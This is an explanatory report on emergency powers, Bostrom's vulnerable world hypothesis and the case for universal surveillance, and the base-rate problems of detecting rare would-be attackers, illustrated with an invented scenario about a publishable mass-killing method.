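# Emergency powers and preventive surveillance as responses to civilizational risk

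## What emergency powers and civilizational risks are

Emergency powers are legal powers that a government may use only in a declared crisis, and that loosen the normal limits on what it can do. Governments use them in wars, epidemics, floods and riots, and nearly every country has some in its laws. Civilizational risks are dangers to human civilization as a whole. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Some writers argue that dangers on this scale could justify measures that democracies normally forbid, such as watching the whole population, detaining people before they have done anything, or closing down a line of research by force. Critics doubt that these measures would work, and many also fear that governments would not give them up.

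In an invented case, which this report calls the recipe case, the intelligence service of a democracy learns that a small group has found a cheap way to kill very large numbers of people that needs no rare materials and little training. The group plans to publish the method in six days, and a general election is seven weeks away. Analysts think their evidence is good but cannot be certain of it, and the government cannot show it to the public because anyone who read it could work out most of the method. Ministers want to search all 60,000 homes in the two districts where they believe the group lives, hold forty suspects without charge, and forbid newspapers and websites to publish anything about the method.

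### Ordinary limits, and what an emergency power does to them

To search a home, police must normally get a warrant by persuading a judge that there is reason to suspect that particular home. Being in the right district is not reason enough. Reading the residents' messages instead would raise much the same objection, since the right to privacy covers both. The detentions are subject to the rule against arbitrary arrest. Under article 9 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may take away someone's liberty only on grounds and by a procedure set out in law. The publishing ban restricts freedom of expression. If no existing law authorizes these steps, the ministers need a new statute and must explain themselves to a few hundred legislators to get it. Courts can then undo what the ministers have done. Voters can remove the ministers in seven weeks, though voters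 who have never heard of the method are poorly placed to judge.

An emergency power can loosen any of these limits. About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* by the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024). These provisions often let the police search homes without a warrant and let the executive censor the press, restrict movement and assembly, and use the army inside the country. In 2017, the constitutions of 118 out of 172 countries allowed the suspension of at least some basic rights. The International Law Association's final report on human rights in emergencies describes how governments monitor people without the usual legal constraints and hold them without charge.

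The limits that other institutions place on a government can also weaken in an emergency. Many heads of state may then issue decrees without having to win a vote. Horváth notes in *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions* that Denmark's King may issue provisional laws in an emergency when parliament cannot assemble. Courts may review the government's acts late or not at all, and the International Law Association adds that judges may be more willing to defer to ministers. Elections can also be delayed, by up to a year under India's emergency rules, according to Houlihan and Underwood (2021) in *Emergency Law Responses and the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Those rules also let legislatures restrict civil liberties that judges would otherwise protect.

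A declaration might give the ministers in the recipe case everything they want within hours, but that depends on the country. Houlihan and Underwood report that parliament, the courts and other oversight bodies work as normal during emergency rule in Spain and Portugal. Horváth finds that only 25 of 40 European constitutions have rules on restricting rights in an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt list six things that emergency provisions have to settle: what counts as an emergency, who declares it, who ends it, who checks that the government stays within the law, who uses the powers, and what the powers are. They call the arrangement paradoxical because it temporarily suspends the constitutional order with the declared aim of restoring it.

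International law also allows a state to derogate from the Covenant, meaning to depart formally and temporarily from some of its duties under the treaty. *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001), a guide from the Human Rights Committee, the UN body that monitors the treaty, sets out the conditions. A public emergency must threaten the life of the nation, and the state must have officially proclaimed it. The state must justify its decision to declare an emergency and show that each measure is strictly required. Some rights stay in force in any emergency, including the right to life and freedom from torture. The forty suspects could still ask a court to rule without delay on whether their detention was lawful.

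A derogating state also has a duty to notify the other parties to the treaty immediately, and the Human Rights Committee wants a clear explanation of the reasons. This is a problem in the recipe case because the ministers are trying to keep their reason secret.

Political theorists also speak of a state of exception, in which a government suspends ordinary law in the name of saving the state or its people. They disagree over whether law can govern a state of exception at all.

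### Civilizational devastation and existential catastrophe

Most emergencies, even terrible ones, do not come close to threatening civilization. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines civilizational devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. His definition comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper on whether new technology could make extreme surveillance necessary.

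Fifteen per cent of today's population is roughly 1.2 billion people. As a share of the world's population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. World output has never fallen by half in recorded history; in the Great Depression it fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less and had mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom's threshold is meant to mark where a disaster becomes bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures, and he thinks that happens well short of human extinction.

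An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, sorts such catastrophes into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives in a terrible form. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, also include inescapable universal oppression, even if it kills nobody. Philosophers still argue over the exact wording. For example, Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, weighs definitions based on lost potential against others based on lost expected value. Under all these definitions, existential catastrophes differ from other disasters because they can never be reversed.

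In one ending to the recipe case, the group publishes, and over two years the method kills 1.5 billion people. The survivors rebuild, and a century later the world is as rich and as free as it was before. This is civilizational devastation, and it would be among the worst things that ever happened, but it is not an existential catastrophe.

In the other ending, the government stops the group and nobody dies. To stop the next group, it builds a system of policing so complete, and other governments copy it so widely, that no later generation anywhere can remove the people who run it. World output keeps growing. This outcome meets neither of Bostrom's two numerical thresholds, though his phrase "at least as bad as" leaves some room to argue that it qualifies. If the oppression is severe enough, it is an existential catastrophe under both Ord's definition and Porter and Gibbons's. A measure against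 one kind of disaster can therefore cause the other kind, so anyone adding up the risks has to include those the measure itself creates.

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025) roughly defines longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. This view also counts the interests of all the people who might live later, which makes a permanent loss far worse than a temporary one with the same death toll. But the case for a government trying to prevent a billion deaths doesn't depend on longtermism.

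### Watching, detaining and prohibiting

The ministers in the recipe case are asking for three different things, and the word "security" tends to blur them.

Searching the 60,000 homes is a form of surveillance, as are reading messages, tracking purchases and putting cameras in the street. Governments use surveillance when they do not yet know whom they are looking for, so nearly all the people they watch will have done nothing wrong. In the two districts, almost every family the police search will have no connection with the group.

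Detention burdens far fewer people, but much more heavily. It also requires identifying specific people. If the analysts have put the wrong person on their list of forty, that person stays in a cell for as long as the mistake lasts. Milder measures, such as taking away someone's passport or barring them from a laboratory, also require a name but do less damage when the name is wrong.

A government can prohibit an activity without identifying who might misuse it. It can forbid everyone from publishing the method, selling an ingredient, working with a certain pathogen, or carrying out a training run (the computation that produces an AI model) above a certain size. The ban also restricts everyone who had a harmless reason to do these things. In the recipe case, that might include doctors who could have used the same knowledge to find a treatment.

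These measures depend on each other in practice. Nobody can enforce a ban without a way to detect breaches, and detecting them achieves little if the police cannot act. Bostrom's term "preventive policing" covers both watching people and stopping them before they commit a grave act. Still, a person can accept one measure and reject another. The United States already requires background checks on people who handle dangerous pathogens, and someone could want these checks extended to other work while rejecting detention without charge entirely.

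### Effectiveness, justification and authority

People arguing about extreme risk often mix up three questions: whether a measure would work, whether it would be right if it did, and who may order it.

Whether the searches would be effective is a factual question that moral theory can't help answer. It depends partly on whether the police could search 60,000 homes in six days and whether they would recognize the method if they found it. If one member of the group is abroad with a copy, the police could search every house in the country and still fail.

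To judge whether a measure is justified, we assume it would succeed and ask whether the lives saved are worth forcing a way into tens of thousands of innocent homes. We also ask whether some acts, such as torturing a suspect to find the last copy, are wrong whatever they achieve. A danger can be a strong reason for a measure without settling whether the measure is justified. Philosophers call this a pro tanto reason, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. Porter and Gibbons argue that existential risk gives significant reason to doubt that justice requires democracy, but they allow that other reasons, self-respect among them, might outweigh it.

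Authority covers who has the right to use a power. Suppose the ministers hesitate, and an army colonel who has read the same evidence sends troops into the two districts. The troops find the method, nobody is hurt, and the group never publishes it. The searches worked, and their benefits may have outweighed their harms, but the colonel still had no right to order them. Letting colonels make such decisions also creates a new danger for the country. Authority also covers how long a power lasts and who can take it away.

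If a measure would not work, the discussion normally ends there, because a useless search of somebody's home does harm without any benefit. Showing that a measure would work does not settle whether it is justified or who has the authority to introduce it. For example, even if total surveillance would prevent a catastrophe, whether any government may introduce it is still an open question.

### Why a strict law is not an emergency power

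Authority also depends on the kind of law a government is using. Suppose the legislature in the recipe case had acted two years earlier. After months of open debate, it passed a statute requiring a licence to buy one of the ingredients, allowing inspectors to visit any buyer, and sending unlicensed buyers to prison for fifteen years. The law is harsh, and many people might think it foolish, but it is not an emergency power. It applies at all times, so no minister has to declare anything to activate it. A court can strike it down if it breaches the constitution, and the next legislature can repeal it. Ministers must still obey all the rules that bound them before.

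An emergency power changes the limits on the people who govern, and a measure can do that without placing a heavy burden on the people who have to obey it. An order that shopkeepers keep a list of their customers is mild, but it is an emergency measure if the minister could issue it only because a declared crisis had removed the need for a vote.

Ordinary laws can tightly restrict dangerous information, and Bostrom gives two American examples. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, all information about how to design or make nuclear weapons is secret from the start, whoever thinks of it, until the government declassifies it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defense agencies can block a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, but the rule doesn't cover inventors who never apply for a patent. A country with a "born secret" statute that covered the recipe might be able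 to forbid its publication without an emergency, if its courts accepted the statute.

The Human Rights Committee makes a similar distinction for treaties, calling derogation "clearly distinct" from the restrictions that a state may place on some rights even in normal times. It considers these restrictions, on movement or assembly for example, generally enough even in a natural catastrophe or a major industrial accident, so a state would have no good reason to derogate from those rights.

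Legislatures often put emergency powers into ordinary statutes, an arrangement that Houlihan and Underwood call the legislative model. Finland's Emergency Powers Act, passed in 2011, gives the executive additional powers in certain kinds of crisis. These are emergency powers even though they come from an ordinary vote, because they can't be used until a crisis occurs and then permit actions that are normally prohibited. Unlike a constitutional state of emergency, the legislative model leaves the regular constitution fully in force. Courts can review the statute and whatever ministers do under it, and the executive remains within its usual constitutional limits.

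Some laws are hard to classify as either emergency powers or ordinary law. Just Security's *Emergency Powers in the Time of Coronavirus…and Beyond* (2020) discusses the US Defense Production Act, under which the executive can make private manufacturers put certain government orders first and can waive antitrust rules. Presidents have used the Act in real crises, but it is part of the regular law, and a president could invoke it without a true emergency to get around the antitrust rules. The International Law Association classes some ordinary legislation as a "de facto" emergency, where lawmakers write emergency powers into permanent law and so move power from the legislature or the courts to the executive. Nobody has declared an emergency in such a case, so the powers don't lapse when a declaration expires, and a parliament can't end them by refusing to renew one.

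## The vulnerable world argument for universal surveillance

The ministers in the recipe case want to search two districts over six days. Bostrom makes the best-known argument for going much further and watching everyone, everywhere, all the time. The argument has six steps and appears in the same paper that defines civilizational devastation.

1. If technology keeps developing, people will at some point discover something that makes civilizational devastation extremely likely under present conditions.
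2. The discovery could let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction, and some of them would do it whatever the cost to themselves.
3. Giving up technology, changing people's motives, and restricting information or materials cannot reliably stop all of them.
4. A state that watched everyone in real time, and intercepted anyone who began preparing an attack, could stop most of them.
5. Such a system takes years to build, and the warning might come only days ahead.
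6. There is therefore a pro tanto reason to build the system before anyone can see the danger.

Bostrom does not set the argument out as a list, and he offers the first step as a hypothesis, not as a fact.

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot uninvent things.

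Bostrom's main illustration is an altered history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote. He asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough.

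Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret further. Even if he convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, the government could not explain the ban in public. Students forced out of their departments would speculate about the reason, some would guess right, and physicists abroad would find the method independently. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, the destruction of the first few cities might lead the authorities to confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants, and execute people on the spot for having the wrong materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

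Bombs this easy to make are physically impossible, but nobody could have known that before doing the physics. In *How civilization could destroy itself*, an onstage interview in April 2019, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, suggested to Bostrom that if large nuclear reactions were easy to start, the Earth would never have been stable enough for life. According to the transcript on the subtitling site Amara, Bostrom answered that people can easily do things that never happen by chance, such as stacking ten blocks. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen 2023) expands on this answer, arguing that random processes produce only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of matter over billions of years, while someone who understands the science can search directly for the dangerous ones.

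### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from cases like this. As Bostrom states it, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make civilizational devastation extremely likely, unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

He uses this phrase for a world with three features, all of which our world has:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
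- **Limited global governance.** No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, especially where states think their vital security is at stake.
- **Diverse motivations.** People and states have the usual human range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual, who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The hypothesis can be true even if no disaster follows, because people might stop developing the relevant technology or change one of the three features in time. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

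### Which dangers call for surveillance

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types, and they need different remedies.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that people with very unusual motives can cause it | "Easy nukes" | Preventive policing in every country, with global governance to make every state take part |
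| 2a | Powerful states gain a strong incentive to use destructive force | "Safe first strike": whichever side launches its nuclear missiles first survives largely unharmed | Global governance |
| 2b | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage | "Worse global warming": a rise of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Global governance and ordinary regulation, with more surveillance only where the damage is hard to observe |
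| 0 | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden and disastrous flaw | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter | Neither remedy directly, though caution by the first user may help |

The last type may be less remote than it sounds, because scientists have made large mistakes about new weapons. In 1954 American scientists expected a bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

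Only Type 1 vulnerabilities provide a strong case for watching everybody. Greenhouse gases take a long time to build up, so a state can punish polluters afterwards and let a few escape. In the safe first strike scenario, the danger comes from governments, and Bostrom thinks stronger control at home might make it worse. He notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

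Whether a technology counts as Type 1 depends on how easy it is to use and how much destruction one use causes. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could release a pathogen that kills billions, a single success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilization, so policing would have to cover every country. Bostrom writes that a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it were otherwise well governed.

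### Why he rejects milder remedies as general solutions

Stopping technological development altogether would mean ending invention almost everywhere. Bostrom considers this unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he favours slowing particular technologies, such as laser methods of enriching uranium, and speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. The delay could be valuable, but it would not solve the problem if attack remained easier than defence.

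He argues against relying on a change in people's motives. He thinks halving the number of people who would destroy civilization would more plausibly reduce the risk by 5 or 10 per cent than by half, because nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require. The number could lie anywhere across several powers of ten.

Suppose that 10,000 people in the world are willing to attack. Suppose also that a technology requires between 1 and 10,000 attackers to devastate civilization, with each tenfold step (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) equally likely. Any technology in this range would then cause devastation. If persuasion cuts the number of willing attackers to 5,000, civilization survives only the technologies that require more than 5,000. On a logarithmic scale, the stretch from 5,000 to 10,000 is about 30 per cent of the last step, or about 7.5 per cent of the whole range. Halving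 the number of willing attackers therefore reduces the risk by only about 7.5 per cent.

Persuasion has a similar weakness against Type 2b dangers. Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person a small share of their income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of under 1 per cent would tempt half the world. Making everyone twice as altruistic would then help only if the saving fell between 1 and 2 per cent.

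Censorship can delay the spread of a dangerous idea, but other people may discover it for themselves. Restricting materials works well when an attack needs something rare, but fails when common items such as glass and batteries are enough. The threat of prison does not deter attackers who are willing to die.

### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

The remaining option is surveillance, which Bostrom illustrates with an imaginary system called the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in all directions and continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. Software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or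 send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors, which would include most buildings and vehicles.

The software blurs intimate body parts, and the system can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Other people and programs watch the officers. In one variation, a hundred randomly chosen citizens see an anonymous version of each suspicious feed, and the authorities receive the feed only if at least ten of them think it needs investigation. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how a government could misuse such a system.

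Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of its output. The $140 is a supposition, not an estimate of what the system would cost. For 8 billion people it comes to $1.12 trillion a year, which is below 1 per cent only if world output exceeds $112 trillion. In 2019 world output was below that level at market exchange rates, but above it when adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries. Growth and inflation have since raised both totals, so $1.12 trillion is now a smaller share of output.

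A budget of $140 a person a year is about 38 cents a day, and it has to cover the device, data transmission, storage, computing, offices and wages. If an officer cost $14,000 a year, far less than in a rich country, one officer for every hundred people would use up the entire budget. The cost therefore depends heavily on how often the software raises false alarms. Bostrom also expects savings, because a working system would nearly eliminate many crimes and cut the cost of police, courts and prisons.

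### Why build it before anyone sees the danger

Bostrom also argues against waiting until a black ball appears before building a surveillance system, because the warning may be too short. A laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill on a huge scale. The authorities would then have days or perhaps hours to respond, while a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. The ministers in the recipe case have only six days before the group publishes, which is too little time to build such a system if their country doesn't already have one.

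Bostrom also doubts that a visible danger would lead states to agree quickly. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible. They could have greatly reduced the risk, and saved more than $10 trillion, by giving up most of their weapons, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. In a note, he mentions the Montreal Protocol as a counterexample. Governments used this treaty to deal successfully with damage to the ozone layer.

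As a compromise, Bostrom suggests building the system in advance and keeping it mostly switched off. He concedes that even an idle system could make oppression more likely, but hopes that technical safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone can use it, would reduce that risk. Building a system carefully in calm times might also prevent a frightened government from building a worse one in a crisis.

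The timing argument makes the proposal much more demanding, because it means a government can't wait for evidence of a particular threat and then ask for powers to match. People have to accept the infrastructure for universal surveillance to guard against a technology that nobody has identified and that may not exist.

### What Bostrom concludes, and what the newspapers reported

Bostrom's conclusion is weaker than the Panopticon might suggest. He says his analysis gives a reason, though one that could be outweighed, to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, but he does not give that probability. He also does not say whether these changes would be desirable overall, which would require weighing their disadvantages. He discusses those only briefly because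 he thinks they are already well known.

In practice, Bostrom would start with smaller steps, such as tracking dangerous biological materials and checking who buys laboratory equipment. He also leaves open who would hold authority. For the hypothesis, he writes, it would in theory be enough if one dominant superpower could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

Journalists who covered the TED interview attributed a stronger view to Bostrom. A week later, the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell reported in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* that he had argued for mass surveillance and suggested putting freedom tags on everyone. Business Insider (2019) reported in its headline that he thinks mass surveillance "might be the only way to save humanity from doom". Futurism's *Big Brother* described the system as one he "is proposing".

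Bostrom told Cherwell at the time that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said it observes that a general capacity to protect civilization from black balls would require extremely effective preventive policing, supported by mass surveillance. The Amara transcript of his talk mostly supports him. He told the audience that the world would probably need both preventive policing and global governance to be safe against the whole range of vulnerabilities, but he never said anyone should build the system. He stressed the "huge downsides" and "massive risks" of both.

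The paper is easier to read as advocacy than the interview. It appeared in the journal *Global Policy* and opens with a box of policy implications. Bostrom writes there that civilization "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to be generally able to deal with inventions of this type, and that the system would sometimes have to be in place before the invention exists. The box lists narrower measures that would give partial protection, but it mentions no danger from surveillance. An official who read only the box could reasonably take it as a recommendation.

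### Is there a black ball, and could anyone see it coming?

The first step of the argument is hard to test. Nielsen points out that it concerns all possible future technologies, so another century without a black ball would not refute it. Even an invention that killed everybody would not prove that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis" that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to arise, even if governance stays as it is. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume something like this without arguing for it. He has come to doubt it, because people could hardly have predicted fire, pandemics or nuclear weapons before they understood them.

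These examples are a good reason not to dismiss the vulnerable world hypothesis, but they don't establish how probable it is. Bostrom makes the strength of his conclusion depend on that probability, so a government cannot use his argument to determine how much privacy its citizens should give up.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the urn metaphor treats invention as random, when real technologies grow out of earlier ones in steps that engineers can trace. He proposes mapping the possible technologies in advance, identifying the black balls, and not developing them. He compares this to car repair, where a novice might despair of finding one broken part among tens of thousands, but a good mechanic knows how the parts connect and which ones tend to fail. Ćirković accepts that a complete map is far off. To those who call it impossible, he replies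 that experts have often been wrong about such things, as when Orville Wright said that no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris.

Bostrom can accept much of this. He adapts the urn by supposing that the balls have textures, which hint at their colour before anyone draws them. But a map of black balls would recreate Szilard's problem, because a list of the easiest ways to destroy civilization would be extremely dangerous to write down. Nielsen suggests that knowing a destructive method exists may be almost enough to bring it about. In his example, the weapons designer Ted Taylor told an interviewer in general terms how simple a crude nuclear bomb could be, and a physicist who read the interview then worked through the design. Mapping therefore looks more useful for broad areas of research than for particular weapons.

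Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, thinks civilization could collapse without any black ball. He argues that white and gray balls can add up to a disaster because modern systems depend on more and more other systems. If a system needs all *n* of its parts, and part *i* fails independently with probability F*ᵢ*, the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F*ₙ*). With a hundred parts that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, this comes to about 63 per cent. A family farm once needed a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbours if it lost them. A modern farm may depend on satellites, microchips and distant servers, and when one of those fails, thousands of farms can lose it at the same time.

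Manheim's hypothesis also rests on assumptions that could be wrong. It assumes that engineers will keep choosing efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, that the economy will never become so abundant that backups are easy to afford, and that weaknesses will stay hard to find. He acknowledges that engineers have deliberately designed computer networks to be resilient. If he is right, though, the High-tech Panopticon would not help much, because nobody in his scenario intends harm. A single worldwide surveillance system would also be one more system that everyone depended on.

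### Who the attackers are

*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises doubts about the apocalyptic residual. Terrorists with a political goal might accept a compromise. People who want destruction for its own sake are much rarer, and probably less competent and less well connected. Some people already want to do terrible things and it seems possible to do them, yet catastrophes have not followed.

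The objection has some force for technologies that still take skill and organization, but it is much weaker for a technology that anyone can use, because competence would then hardly matter. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the consequences, or over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. He offers no survey or count to support that figure, but he points out that two organized groups, Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

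Ćirković raises a different problem, that surveillance might enlarge the apocalyptic residual. He names it the Ye Wenjie effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and the regime brands her a traitor and sends her to a labour brigade. Years later, having come to despise humanity, she invites an alien civilization to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. Expanding surveillance could then start a vicious circle in which repression produces more would-be destroyers and their existence justifies more repression. He recommends limiting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing the people they have damaged.

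Ćirković cites a character in a novel and scholars of totalitarianism, but he does not measure how often repression turns people into would-be mass killers. Bostrom's arithmetic suggests another reply. If halving the apocalyptic residual lowers the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, doubling it should raise the risk by only about as much. The same reasoning would make Ćirković's programme of deradicalization less valuable. Both radicalization and deradicalization matter more if the number of attackers a technology requires is close to the number that exist, since a modest change in either direction could then determine whether a catastrophe happens.

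### Whether surveillance is the right remedy, and in whose hands

The forum post also lists alternatives that Bostrom's third step might seem to rule out too quickly. Governments could confine some research to their own laboratories, stop journals from publishing certain results, monitor who buys particular materials, or psychologically screen people who work with them. Several overlapping defences might be safer than one, because a single system that seemed to work would tempt governments to neglect other defences.

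Bostrom agrees with a good deal of this. In the TED interview he endorsed having four or five places in the world that make DNA to order, instead of a machine in every laboratory. He argues only that such measures don't cover every black ball. But his case for surveillance rests partly on how he defines the threat. A Type 1 technology makes devastation extremely likely under present conditions, so a pathogen would not count if good vaccines or masks that could contain it were already available. Nobody knows how many technologies will meet this definition and stay dangerous long enough to require universal monitoring.

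Even an excellent surveillance system would have costs. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* starts with a best case in which good people run the system, it works extremely well, voters everywhere have agreed to it, and it covers the world. Even then, people who know that someone is always watching may stop exploring strange ideas, and trusting a friend may mean less when everybody is under guard. The post then drops the assumptions one at a time:

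- If bad people run the system, they can use it to stop peaceful protests and keep themselves in power.
- If it works poorly, people bear the costs without getting the protection.
- If voters have not agreed to it, they have less reason to comply and less control over how officials use it.
- If some countries stay outside, attackers can work from there.

A commenter who works for Bostrom replied that the paper already treats effective global governance as necessary alongside surveillance. That answers the last point, but requiring both makes the proposal harder to achieve.

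The most serious worry raised in the post is about the people in charge. If surveillance blocks every other route to mass destruction, someone who wants to do great harm has a strong reason to join the surveillance service. Software could replace some of the officials, but attackers would then try to fool the software. A government that can prevent a catastrophe may also have other priorities. Bostrom writes that with effective global governance the solution to a safe first strike "becomes trivial", because the authority could forbid it. He also suggests that this authority might keep nuclear weapons, so people would have to trust it with weapons it had forbidden to everyone else.

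Nielsen is more hopeful, though he calls Bostrom's solution extreme and suspects that there are others. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, and he is surprised at how little harm large technology companies and American intelligence seem to have done with such knowledge. He does not offer them as models, but he takes the difference from the Stasi as a sign that design matters. He asks whether engineers could build "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would protect existing freedoms while suppressing catastrophic risks. Most past systems had little outside oversight, so there may be obvious improvements that nobody has tried. Nielsen has not designed such a system, and technology companies are an imperfect guide to what a state would do because they cannot arrest their customers.

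Scholars also disagree about whom such a system should protect. Sears (2020) argues in *Existential security* that treating threats to humanity as matters of national security could make them worse. He wants security policy to protect humankind as a whole, through mutual restraint and resilience as well as new capabilities. His concern fits Bostrom's own admission that stronger control at home may raise the risk of war between states. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in the subtitle of their reply to Sears, also titled *Existential security*, whether the result would be "safeguarding humanity or globalising power".

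Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry have misunderstood Bostrom. He says the measures Bostrom describes increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat, so a world without a grave danger would not need a Panopticon. This defence is hard to combine with the timing argument. To keep surveillance in proportion to a threat, a government has to know roughly how large the threat is, but Bostrom's reason for building the system early is that it may be too late by the time anyone knows.

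## Whether surveillance can find rare attackers

Bostrom's argument depends on the state being able to identify would-be attackers before they act. Their base rate, or share of the population being searched, is so low that even a very accurate detector would mostly raise false alarms.

### One dangerous person in a million

Suppose that one in a million people, or about 8,000 worldwide, are dangerous, which is close to Bostrom's guess. Suppose that a detector flags 99 per cent of them and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

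| | Dangerous people | Harmless people |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 8,000 | about 8 billion |
| Flagged | 7,920 | about 8 million |
| Not flagged | 80 | about 7.992 billion |

A flagged person has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. In general, if *p* is the base rate, *s* is the share of dangerous people the detector catches, and *f* is the share of harmless people it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged person is dangerous is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Here that is 0.099 per cent. The flag raises the chance almost a thousandfold, but from a starting point of one in a million.

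Bostrom expects that after an easily made bomb had destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 7,920 plotters in custody, that ratio allows 792,000 innocent prisoners, which is a false-alarm rate of 0.0099 per cent, or about one in 10,000, among 8 billion harmless people. The hypothetical detector would produce ten times as many false alarms.

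A system that watches people continuously has many chances to make a mistake. If the daily error rate is 0.1 per cent and each day's errors are independent, about 31 per cent of harmless people (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵), or roughly 2.4 billion, would trigger at least one false alarm in a year.

The results depend heavily on the base rate. If one person in 100,000 were dangerous, the same detector would flag about a hundred innocent people per attacker instead of a thousand. The ministers in the recipe case have a much easier task than a world surveillance system because their analysts have already narrowed the search. If the group used five of the 60,000 homes and the police wrongly suspected 0.1 per cent of the rest, the police would suspect 60 innocent households, or twelve for each guilty one.

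Bostrom's system would mostly look for preparations rather than dangerous personalities, which could help a great deal. He notes that its success would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they resemble things people should be free to do. Hardly anyone enriches uranium at home for innocent reasons, so a detector for that might have a false-alarm rate far below one in 10,000. The rate could be far higher if an attack needed only glass and batteries.

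### When a single attacker is enough

The detector also misses 80 attackers, and how much that matters depends on the weapon. Bostrom thinks devastating civilization with the easy bomb might take a willing attacker in each of several hundred cities. Eighty attackers could kill tens of millions of people, but they would probably be too few to devastate civilization. In that case, the surveillance would have prevented that outcome.

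The same detector would be much less useful against a pathogen that one person could release to kill billions. If each of the 80 attackers it missed had only a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55 per cent. To miss only one attacker in 8,000, the system would have to catch 99.9875 per cent of them. Bostrom thinks it plausible that states could deal with "a considerable chunk" of Type 1 dangers using existing surveillance technology, but he writes that a pathogen like this would call for "virtually perfect reliability". Engineers could catch more attackers by lowering the detector's threshold for flagging someone, but it would then flag more innocent people.

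### Checking again

The state could run a second check on everyone the detector flags, then a third, and act only against people who fail every check. If the checks are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the number of false positives falls very quickly with each check.

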